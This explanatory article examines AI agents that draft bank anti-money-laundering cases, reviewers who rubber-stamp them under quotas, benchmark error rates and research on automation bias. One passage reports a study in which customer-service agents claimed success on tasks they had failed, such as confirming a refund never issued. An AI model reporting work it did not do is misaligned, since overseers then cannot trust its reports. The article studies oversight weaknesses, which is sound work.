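# Automation bias, case quotas and rubber-stamped sign-off in bank financial crime compliance

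## What does a bank reviewer sign when an AI agent has drafted the case?

Financial crime compliance is the work banks do to keep criminals from moving money through their accounts. Laws in most countries require banks to check who their customers are, compare names with sanctions lists, monitor transactions, and report suspected crime to the authorities. Software does most of the monitoring and raises an alert when it finds a pattern that may need investigation. Until recently, a person did nearly all the work that followed, which meant looking up the records, working out what had happened, writing it down and deciding what to do.

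Since 2025, banks have begun to hand much of that work to AI agents, programs built on large language models that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agent investigates the alert and drafts the case with a proposed conclusion, and a person signs off on it. The sign-off turns the draft into the bank's decision, and banks and their suppliers cite it as proof that a human remains in charge. The protection it gives depends on what the reviewer does before signing. People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to go along with it when it is wrong, and a reviewer with an hourly case quota has little time to check its work.

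### One alert, worked by hand

Suppose a café owner in the United States deposits about $3,100 in cash into a business account ten times in 15 days. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for this pattern. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, gives a similar filter as an example, for cash transactions of around $3,000 that total some $30,000 over 15 days. (The FFIEC is the council through which federal bank regulators set common examination standards, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.) The rule is meant to detect structuring, the illegal practice of splitting a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report that US banks must file on cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day.

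Ten deposits prove very little, though, because the café may have had a good fortnight. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, and the bank regulators explain in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits at or near the $10,000 line do not oblige a bank to report a customer unless it also knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rule. Somebody therefore has to check whether there are grounds for that suspicion.

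A junior analyst usually reviews the alert first, checking what the café told the bank about its business, how these deposits compare with last year's, who made them and where the money went next. This first-level review usually takes five to ten minutes, according to *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from Sanction Scanner, which sells anti-money-laundering (AML) software. The analyst then chooses a disposition, either closing the alert as not suspicious, with a note of the reason, or escalating it to a senior investigator, who may spend two to eight hours on it.

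Suppose the senior investigator finds that the money goes out on the day it arrives, to a company with no visible connection to coffee. The investigator writes up the findings with a recommendation, and a final decision maker, either one officer or a committee, decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place; FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement. The bank must report suspected laundering of $5,000 or more. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and the period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, which may be some time after the alert. The bank may also monitor the customer more closely or end the relationship.

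Banks routinely give escalated alerts a second review, but they usually review a closed alert again only if they sample it for quality assurance (QA). If the café's deposits were criminal and the junior analyst closed the alert, probably nobody would catch the mistake.

Reviewing a sanctions alert is a narrower task. The analyst compares names, birth dates and locations to decide whether the customer or payee is the person on the list or somebody with a similar name. The vast majority of these alerts are false positives, according to *Agentic AI* (Hassouneh, 2025), a blog post by a product manager at Nasdaq Verafin, which sells compliance software to banks and credit unions. Customer checks are much broader. For a high-risk customer, the bank carries out enhanced due diligence (EDD), a review of the whole relationship that covers earlier cases, transactions, risk factors and negative news.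 *Agentic EDD Analyst* (2026), a Nasdaq Verafin product sheet, describes reviews that take hours and often lead to no further action.

### The same alert with an agent

OnePay, a US financial technology company, has published an account of its own AML agent, and a similar system would handle the café alert as follows. The alert starts the investigation automatically. The agent loads the company's compliance procedures and fetches the customer profile, the risk scores and the full list of transactions. In a second phase, it compares what it has with known laundering patterns and the company's risk thresholds, without fetching more. It then searches the open web, where it might look for news about the café or its owner. Finally, it writes the agent draft, a report with an executive summary, an analysis of the transactions, a risk assessment, a list of red flags, the web findings and a proposed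 disposition. A separate log records the data the agent pulled and its reasoning.

A human reviewer then approves, edits or rejects the draft. In Oracle's version, as American Banker describes it, the reviewer receives a file that contains the transactions that looked abnormal. Reviewers who think the agent missed something can send the case back for more steps before they confirm or deny the recommended decision.

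What the reviewer sees varies by product. Nasdaq Verafin's tool for EDD reviews shows a summary that explains the agent's recommendation, with areas of interest highlighted, short digests of each source and suggested next steps. The agent either has found material evidence that a person should investigate or is confident that no further human investigation is necessary. For a sanctions alert, the recommendation is "Acknowledge" or "Review". Hassouneh writes that it comes with the relevant comparisons of name, birth date and location, and with the analyst's documentation already filled in. In the EDD tool, the reviewer can still see the underlying records, but has to open them one source at a time, after reading a summary that already contains the agent's recommendation.

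Much of the work that an AI agent takes over is drudgery that few investigators will miss. Jason Somrak, who runs financial crime products at Oracle's financial services arm and used to work in the field at two US banks, told American Banker that an investigator working manually goes through all the internal systems, follows the procedure, types a long narrative about what triggered the alert and what the evidence shows, and then decides. With an agent, only the decision is left. But an analyst who had to explain in writing why ten cash deposits were innocent had some reason to look at the deposits first, while a reviewer can approve an agent's explanation without looking at them.

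This work occupies 4,000 to 6,000 investigators at the largest banks. Somrak, a supplier, expects agents to automate at least 80% of it, though he thinks the banks may need five to ten years to get there. He is candid about the job that would remain for people, saying the aim is to "turn the humans into labelers for a decision engine".

### Deployments in 2026

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses Nasdaq Verafin's agents for EDD reviews and sanctions alerts. *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by Nasdaq Verafin, credits the agents with cutting the time spent on both by 50%. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports a similar claim from the bank itself, that the agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. According to the supplier, FNBO's investigators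 still do the "higher-value, holistic analysis". David Dawson, the officer responsible for AML at the bank, says on Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* page that the agents pick out 100% of the cases that need further review in the bank's QA, but does not give the number of cases behind that figure. The figure also describes the agents' work before anyone signs, so it doesn't show whether the people at FNBO would notice a draft that was wrong.

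The supplier reports higher figures. In a June announcement, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) put the reduction in sanctions review workload at up to 90% and in EDD time at up to 50%, based on initial customer results, and counted more than 650 institutions as users. The 90% is a maximum, and the figure for sanctions alerts is 50% at both FNBO and a large credit union quoted on the supplier's product page.

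FIS, which runs core banking software for thousands of institutions, is building its Financial Crimes AI Agent with Anthropic, using Claude models for the reasoning. The Canadian bank BMO and New York's Amalgamated Bank are the first to work with it. FIS (2026) announced the project in May and planned general availability for the second half of the year. The agent is meant to gather evidence as soon as a case opens, compare the activity with known patterns and bring the riskiest cases to an investigator, who would keep control of every decision. Before the product was on general sale, FIS forecast in one passage that investigations would shrink "from hours to minutes" and in another "from days to minutes".

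FIS intends to evaluate the agent on whether it lowers the cost per case, reduces low-value manual work and shortens review time. FIS also expects fewer false positives and better SAR narratives, but none of its three criteria would measure whether investigators correct the agent's mistakes.

OnePay is more cautious and gives no figure for time saved. It says its agent does the legwork, while a human analyst makes the final call on every report. It also reports that early on, when given loose instructions, the agent skipped data sources or jumped to conclusions. The company fixed this by making the agent follow the fixed order of phases described above. When the agent misapplied a policy, the policy was usually ambiguous.

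Some deployments are phasing out the reviewer's signature altogether. The same June announcement from Nasdaq Verafin included "auto-dispositioning", which lets agents handle false positives from start to finish and pass on only the alerts that need a closer look. Each bank sets how much human review to keep. This is hard to reconcile with Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic Sanctions Analyst*, a product sheet in which the supplier promises to keep humans "firmly in control of final decisioning". At a bank that turns the option on, people control the settings and can inspect reports on the agents' performance, but nobody decides on the individual alerts that the agents close.

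### What a signature can show

Where a person still signs, the risk is rubber-stamping, which means approving a draft without examining it closely enough to find out whether it is wrong. Reviewers who do this are not necessarily lazy or dishonest. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated output instead of searching and judging for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In the café case, suppose the agent proposes closing the alert even though the transaction list in the file shows the cash leaving for an unrelated company on the same day. A reviewer who approves the draft makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. Now suppose the agent never looked at the owner's second account, where the same thing is happening. If the draft does not mention that account and the reviewer does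 not think to check, the result is an omission error, a problem missed because the machine did not point it out. OnePay's early agent, which skipped data sources, would have made omission errors more likely.

Automation complacency means checking a machine too little because it has seemed reliable so far. It is closely related to automation bias, which concerns what someone decides rather than how closely they watch the machine, though in practice one often leads to the other.

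Throughput targets also limit the time a reviewer can spend on each case. A throughput target is a required number of cases per hour, shift or week, whether the bank sets a formal quota or managers simply expect it. At five to ten minutes per alert, a first-level analyst gets through six to twelve an hour. If an agent halves the time and the bank doubles the number it expects, the reviewer has two and a half to five minutes per alert to read the narrative, open any records that seem worth checking, and decide. Any time spent repeating the agent's work reduces the saving that justified buying the agent. FFIEC tells US examiners to verify that a bank has enough staff to review its alerts and that it does not set the volume of alerts solely to suit the staff it has. A bank could meet both requirements and still give each draft very little attention.

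The paperwork will not reveal much of this, and a closed alert may have hardly any. FFIEC's manual still advises banks to document decisions not to file a SAR, but it refers examiners to newer guidance from FinCEN. Under that guidance, banks have no duty to document these decisions, and a short statement will usually suffice if they choose to. Examiners also focus on whether the bank has a sound decision process. If it has one and followed it, they should not criticize a failure to file unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

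When an AI agent drafts the case, the file comes with a complete narrative and supporting evidence, however long the reviewer spent on it. A conference presentation hosted by the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, describes bad practice as a case where the AI makes the decision, a human rubber-stamps it and there is no audit trail. An audit trail like the one OnePay keeps helps someone check the agent's reasoning, but it records what the agent did, so a reviewer who opened none of the sources could leave the same log, narrative and signature as one who opened them all.

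A high approval rate does not show whether a reviewer is checking the drafts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong (an invented figure). A perfect reviewer approves 980 and corrects 20, while someone who signs everything without reading approves all 1,000. Both make the right decision on the same 98% of cases. They differ only in their catch rate, the share of wrong drafts they correct, which is 100% for the first and zero for the second. A bank cannot calculate this rate from its sign-off records alone, because those records do not identify which drafts were wrong.

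## What mistakes does the sign-off have to catch?

How much a reviewer's catch rate matters depends on how often the agent's drafts are wrong and what kinds of mistakes they contain. The most direct public evidence comes from L1 AML Bench, a test of AI models on first-level alert investigations. Bretton AI, which sells AI agents for this work, released it in December 2026. Randall (2026) reported the results in *Can AI spot AML red flags?* for the trade publication InvestmentNews.

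### L1 AML Bench

Bretton tested 14 frontier models on 79 cases. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate, defensible record of the investigation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate (43%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). With only 79 cases, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

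Overall, the models reached the same decision as the human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also had adequate reasoning and documentation. Out of 100 such drafts, a reviewer would receive about 35 with the wrong disposition, 37 with the right disposition but an inadequate record, and 28 that were fit to sign. The 37 are easy to approve because a reviewer who considers only the disposition will agree with it. The inadequate record causes problems later, when a senior investigator or an examiner relies on it.

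The average pass rate fell to 13% in complicated cases, where the customer had dealt with ten or more counterparties (the people and companies on the other side of the transactions). No model passed on 24 of the 79 cases (30%), so a bank that ran several of these models on the same alert and picked the best draft would still have had nothing fit to sign in those cases.

Eight of the 14 models also missed necessary escalations, the more dangerous error, more often than they flagged innocent activity. For 11 of the models, at least 70% of the incorrect decisions came from errors of judgment rather than a lack of data. Will Lawrence, Bretton's chief executive, told InvestmentNews that models "can identify warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion".

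### How far the scores carry over to a bank

Bretton AI sells banks AI agents built for regulated work, so it had a commercial reason to build a test on which off-the-shelf models do badly. Its *What ‘Bank-Grade’ Agentic AI Really Means* argues that banks should buy such agents instead of adapted general-purpose technology. Its *AI-native managed services for AML* offers to replace a bank's outsourced alert reviewers at half the price per case. That doesn't make the results wrong, but they would be more convincing if somebody without a product to sell repeated them.

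The systems that banks deploy also differ from the models in the test. A deployed agent works from the bank's own procedures, and its developers can correct it when it goes wrong, as OnePay did when its early agent skipped data sources. This kind of engineering seems to help. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system that had to cite evidence for each major claim. It also tested each recommendation by changing a key fact, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty, to see whether the decision and the explanation changed sensibly. On synthetic data, requiring evidence reduced the number of invented figures and policies. An agent tuned to one bank might well beat 43%, but nobody can tell from the benchmark by how much.

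Bretton also used the analysts' decisions as the answer key, and counted a model as wrong wherever it disagreed with them. Some of the 35% disagreement may be analyst error, and in some of the cases where models and analysts agreed, both may have been wrong. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a paper on an AI tool for drafting SARs, describes handwritten narratives as inconsistent and prone to omissions and misinterpretation. The tool's developers had an interest in criticizing manual work, but the point is plausible.

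The 65% match rate depends on the mix of cases. If few alerts are suspicious, a program that closed every alert would match the analysts' decisions almost perfectly but catch no crime. A bank that tests its own agent therefore has to count missed escalations separately.

### Wrong facts, missing facts and wrong conclusions

Some errors need very little attention from a reviewer. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) analyzed about 7,000 checks that an AI system made on 200 applications. The researchers separated mistakes that evaluators could recognize and correct at once, such as misspellings and false alarms, from real problems that the system had missed. They estimated that 76% of the checks needed no manual validation, including those with obviously wrong results, such as a misplaced digit. A reviewer would probably be just as quick to correct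 a café's deposits listed as $31,000 each instead of $3,100.

A missing record is harder to notice, but a bank can often find it mechanically. The bank knows which accounts the café owner holds, and the agent's log shows which ones the agent opened. A checklist or a simple program can compare the two and flag the second account that the agent never looked at, without the reviewer having to work out what the café is doing.

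This only works if somebody knows in advance which records belong in the file, and nobody does when an investigator is following money from account to account. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an academic benchmark unrelated to Bretton's despite the name, tested an agent running on GPT-6 Astra on 24 cryptocurrency cases, mostly thefts. The agent started from a few known transfers and had to find the rest. In the median case, 95% of the transfers it submitted were correct, but it found only 66% of those in the answer key. In the three largest cases, it found less than 2%. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, it submitted 2,085 transfers, 94% of them correct, while the answer key contained 199,518.

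A reviewer who spot-checked the Bybit submission would have found nearly every line correct, but checking what is in a draft doesn't show what the agent left out. Some omissions were harmless. In one case, 192 of the 193 transfers that the agent had seen but not submitted were for zero value. But in another case, a log of the records the agent fetched would have shown perfect coverage, because it retrieved all 189 relevant transfers. It then submitted only six, and the only correct one was the clue it had started with.

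The hardest error to catch is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct and complete facts. Suppose the café draft lists all ten deposits, gives the right total, and includes the same-day transfers to the unrelated company. It then explains the deposits as takings from a street festival and the transfers as payments to a supplier, and proposes closing the alert. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to check records outside the summary to see whether the company really supplies the café, and work out an alternative explanation, which together make up most of the investigation the agent was supposed to save.

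Valid citations don't show that a decision is right either. The system that Torres and colleagues built scored 0.98 out of 1 for citation validity but only 0.62 for its escalation decisions, a score that both missed and needless escalations lower. A reviewer who clicked on the citations would usually have found a valid source, even where the decision was wrong.

AI models can also misapply real evidence. *ReguSim* (2026), which tests AI models on the surveillance of financial trading, includes cases in which models treated suspicious trades nearby as evidence against an innocent trade they had to judge. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on broader financial tasks, one response contradicted evidence the agent had retrieved. The share of responses with at least one made-up claim rose from 12.2% on the easiest tasks to 19.6% on the hardest. If alert investigations follow the same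 pattern, made-up claims will be most common in drafts on the hardest alerts, and those drafts will also take the longest to check.

Fluent writing makes all this worse, because reviewers use the narrative to decide how much checking a case deserves. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. Analysts said its AI-written narratives let them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible before committing to a full investigation. This is sensible when the narrative is right, but when a wrong narrative makes the activity look innocent, analysts never do the full investigation.

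Having a second AI model read the drafts may not solve the problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that reported success on tasks they had failed, for instance by confirming a refund that was never issued. Five AI models judged from the transcripts whether the agents had done the work, and they gave higher marks to transcripts with confident language, whatever the real outcome. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result is not evidence about human readers. It is still a reason to test an AI checker before trusting it with drafts that end in a confident conclusion.

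### Why a wrong closure stays hidden

If the agent wrongly escalates the café alert and the reviewer approves, a senior investigator spends a few hours on the case and probably finds the innocent explanation, so the bank learns of the mistake. If the agent wrongly closes the alert and the reviewer approves, the café owner will not complain. Unless the case is sampled for QA, the bank may not learn of the mistake until the police call, if it learns of it at all.

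A bank therefore gets plenty of feedback about cases it wrongly flagged and very little about those it wrongly cleared. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated what can happen when a system learns from such feedback. The simulation used simple rules and synthetic screening alerts, with no language models. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. After a change in regulation left the screen flagging too many people, a program tried adjustments and kept any that reduced the errors visible in recent cases.

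False positives fell, as intended, but often because the program had loosened the screen. In 49 of 90 runs, the final screen missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 80% on average, although its false-positive rate was as good as that of a screen with the correct rule, which missed about 2%. When the program had to test each change against past cases with known answers, it made no harmful changes. The simulation began with a screen that flagged too much, so the pressure was always toward loosening. Banks that buy agents to reduce false positives start in a similar position.

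The same problem affects the results that suppliers advertise. Bretton AI presents it as a success that one customer's escalations from first-level review fell by about 95%. It may be one, but escalations fall both when an agent stops passing on innocent cases and when it closes guilty ones, so we can't tell from the percentage alone which happened.

### How many misses remain after sign-off

A short calculation shows what the reviewer adds. Let N be the number of alerts and p the share that are really suspicious, so that N × p alerts ought to go to a senior investigator. The agent wrongly proposes closing a share m of those, its miss rate. The reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong closures, which is the catch rate for this kind of error, and the share 1 − c gets through. Multiplying these together gives:

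remaining misses = N × p × m × (1 − c)

In this illustrative example, an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 2% are suspicious, and misses 25% of the suspicious ones. These inputs do not come from L1 AML Bench or any bank. The agent wrongly proposes closing 50 of the 200 suspicious alerts. The table shows what happens next, assuming the reviewers change nothing else.

| Catch rate | Wrong closures corrected | Suspicious cases still missed | Drafts approved unchanged |
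|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5 | 45 | 99.95% |
| 0% (no real check) | 0 | 50 | 100% |

The careful reviewers miss 10 suspicious cases and the careless ones miss 45, but both groups approve nearly every draft, and their approval rates differ by only about a third of a percentage point. If reviewers also corrected needless escalations, both approval rates would fall somewhat, which could easily hide a gap that small.

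A better agent helps, but only a much better one would make up for a poor check. If reviewers catch only 10% of wrong closures, the agent's miss rate would have to fall from 25% to below 6% for the bank to do as well as it does with the careful reviewers. Wrong closures would then be so rare that reviewers might catch an even smaller share of them.

The agent should be compared with the analysts it replaced, who also missed suspicious alerts. Suppose that, working by hand, they missed 15% of the 200 suspicious alerts, or 30. The agent and careful reviewers together miss 10, which is a clear improvement, but with careless reviewers the total is 45, which is worse than having no agent. To match the analysts in this example, reviewers must catch 40% of the suspicious alerts the agent misses.

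The catch rate in the formula has to be measured on the mistakes the agent actually makes. If the agent gets cases with a dozen counterparties wrong, a hurried reviewer will probably struggle with them too, and a catch rate measured on easier cases will be too high. Few developers measure the catch rate. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the research on such tools, found that evaluations largely leave out tests with human users, and it recommended that they cover the risk of automation bias. L1 AML Bench, too, scores the models' output before any reviewer has seen it.

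## Why do people accept a wrong machine conclusion?

Psychologists were studying this question decades before banks had AI agents. By the 1990s, airlines had automated much of the cockpit, partly to reduce human error, and some researchers suspected that the automation was also causing errors. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, tested this idea in a series of flight simulations. They divided the mistakes into omission and commission errors, a distinction still in use.

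### The flight simulations

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the map showed the plane passing a marked point, the student had to press the right button. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

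Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Those with the aid made more errors when it gave wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Their catch rate for wrong instructions, the measure used for a bank's sign-off, was about 35%.

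Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. They gained more on the events where the aid was right than they lost where it was wrong. Similarly, a bank's overall accuracy might rise after it introduces an agent, even if reviewers miss more of the cases that the agent gets wrong.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no measurable difference to the number of errors, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction from the aid or telling students that they must check every instruction. Explaining automation bias to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. A reminder to verify, printed above each agent draft, is therefore unlikely to help a bank much.

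The participants were students earning course credit, and nothing bad happened if they pressed the wrong button. But Skitka reports that professional pilots flying in crews of two also showed the bias in a parallel NASA study.

### Five explanations

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide limited attention, according to a summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on language models' advice. This doesn't explain why a reviewer's attention would go elsewhere. Researchers have proposed several reasons, which predict different behavior from an investigator who receives the misleading café draft, with its story of festival takings and supplier payments.

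One reason is that people want to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. It cites an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), where people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. If effort is the main cause, the reviewer will fix a misplaced digit in the café draft but won't spend ten minutes finding out whether the supplier is real. The reviewer will also prefer whichever disposition takes less work. If approving takes one click and rejecting means writing a new narrative, some reviewers will approve drafts they doubt.

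Learned trust, by contrast, depends on what the reviewer has seen before. Somebody who has found 200 drafts correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Checking should then decline over weeks and recover after a mistake comes to light. In their review of earlier research, Beck and colleagues note that people rely on a system more, and make more errors with it, when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Bank reviewers are likely to come to trust the agent too much because they seldom hear about the closures that they and the agent both got wrong.

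Trust can't be the whole explanation, though. The students in Skitka's first experiment underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A reviewer who complains about the agent may be just as likely to approve a bad draft as one who admires it.

Anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one hears, could mislead even a reviewer who works hard. The reviewer might see in the transaction list that the cash leaves on the day it arrives, but read the transfers as prompt payment of bills because the draft has already called the recipient a supplier. More time would not necessarily help. The reviewer might also correct the draft too little, for instance by raising the café's risk rating from low to medium when the right decision was to escalate. Bengio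 and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their text and their own opinions moved toward those the chatbot suggested.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less responsible for a decision when they share it. In Skitka's first experiment, the students who most agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds. They answered the question afterward, so some may have been explaining their mistakes. At a bank, the agent works on the case before the reviewer sees it, and a senior investigator or the QA team may look at it later. If reviewers relax because someone else may check the case after them, they should be more careless with escalations, which always get a second look, than with closures, which usually don't. If they relax because the agent has already decided, they should be careless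 with both. Either way, another signature may achieve less than a bank expects, just as a second crew member did.

Finally, people may search less for evidence against a conclusion once they have one. A reviewer who checks the café draft by clicking on its citations will find them valid and may stop there. The draft doesn't cite the company register, which would show who owns the supposed supplier. If this is the main problem, a bank's access logs should show reviewers opening the records the draft cites and few others. But the logs can't show whether a reviewer who opened the contrary record explained it away or looked at it without taking it in.

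Tired reviewers seem especially likely to look only at what the AI has highlighted. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of 37 studies, links this habit to the mental fatigue of searching through text and images. The highlighting in Nasdaq Verafin's EDD tool saves time only when it marks the right areas.

Several of these explanations probably apply at once, and nobody knows in what proportions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on the European Union's AI law, describes the causes of automation bias in high-risk uses of AI, and the remedies for it, as scientifically uncertain. This is a practical problem for a bank because a remedy for one cause can leave another untouched. Making drafts easier to reject should help reviewers who are saving effort, but not those who believe the festival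 story.

### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

The aid in the flight simulations gave short instructions. A language model also gives reasons, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment so far, a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan.

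All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual references. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

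The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice got only about 62% of the other three right, a drop of nearly 30 points and twice the drop in the overall average. An average that includes correct drafts can therefore understate the damage done by wrong ones.

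Automation bias, where people accept bad advice they would otherwise have rejected, may explain only part of the drop. The trial compared good advice with bad advice and had no group working without AI. Because the comparison group had correct answers to consult, a physician who ignored ChatGPT entirely might also have scored below 90.5%. Every participant took the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it was not enough to make bad advice harmless.

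The physicians could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and only about 70% looked at them, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical research digest. Bank reviewers have less protection in this respect, because they normally can't avoid the agent's draft, which is the case file.

Reviewers may still miss an agent's bad reasoning when it shows its evidence, although suppliers might argue that the evidence gives them a chance to spot it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

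Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They add that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Few studies follow people for long, and researchers have little access to data from real use. A 75-minute trial can't show how six months of mostly correct drafts affect a reviewer's habits.

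### Experts doing their own work

Experts in a familiar job may be much less vulnerable to automation bias than the physicians' results suggest. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies that found the bias with studies that didn't. Of those that found it, five had recruited crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and given them tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others had tested people with medical training on tasks outside their normal work.

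Among studies in which experts did a realistic version of their own job, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. They also note that the studies that found bias more often involved predictions about the future, which are harder to check. With so few studies, it is difficult to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

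Recent work in pathology partly supports their view. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. Adopting a wrong AI output harmed accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, or 0.2%. That figure is low partly because the model displayed a wrong prediction only 120 times, so harm occurred in about 10% of the cases where it could have. The 10% figure is more useful for a bank, although it leaves out any pathologists who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

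In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these, the switch corrected a mistake, but in the other 38, the expert gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, the experts must have switched to its answer more than 7% of the time.

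### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite error of trusting advice less because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people turn against an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans overall. *AI Consilium* also describes a result in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Algorithm aversion may partly explain this.

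A bank reviewer with this attitude would escalate the café even if the festival explanation were true and well documented. The bank would discover needless escalations sooner than wrong closures, so it might press its reviewers to trust the agent more.

Experience with AI seems to affect whether people trust it too little or too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 people in nine countries on hypothetical national security decisions. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The pattern may not hold in banks, because answering a survey about an imaginary decision is very different from signing off a real one. If it does hold, a short introduction to the new agent could make some overly suspicious reviewers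 too trusting.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

The experiments closest to bank compliance come from Feedzai, a Portuguese company that sells fraud-detection software. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline online purchases that were hard for a retailer's own model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation of the score as well.

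When analysts saw the score, their average decision time fell from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy also fell, from 62% to 51%. Half the purchases were fraudulent, so the analysts did about as well as if they had guessed. This looks like automation bias, but analysts who followed the same score should have agreed with each other more often. Their agreement instead fell from 77% to 63% on the small set of purchases that all three reviewed.

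In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as in the retailer's real review queue, and the analysts could escalate a case to a senior colleague. This time, the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds.

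The improvement came mostly from approving more legitimate purchases. The analysts caught just under half of the fraud with or without the score. Somebody who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time and caught no fraud. With the score, the analysts escalated 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9% and reported more confidence in their decisions. Fewer escalations save money for a company selling to retailers, but in money-laundering work they could also mean that analysts have stopped asking for help with cases they don't understand.

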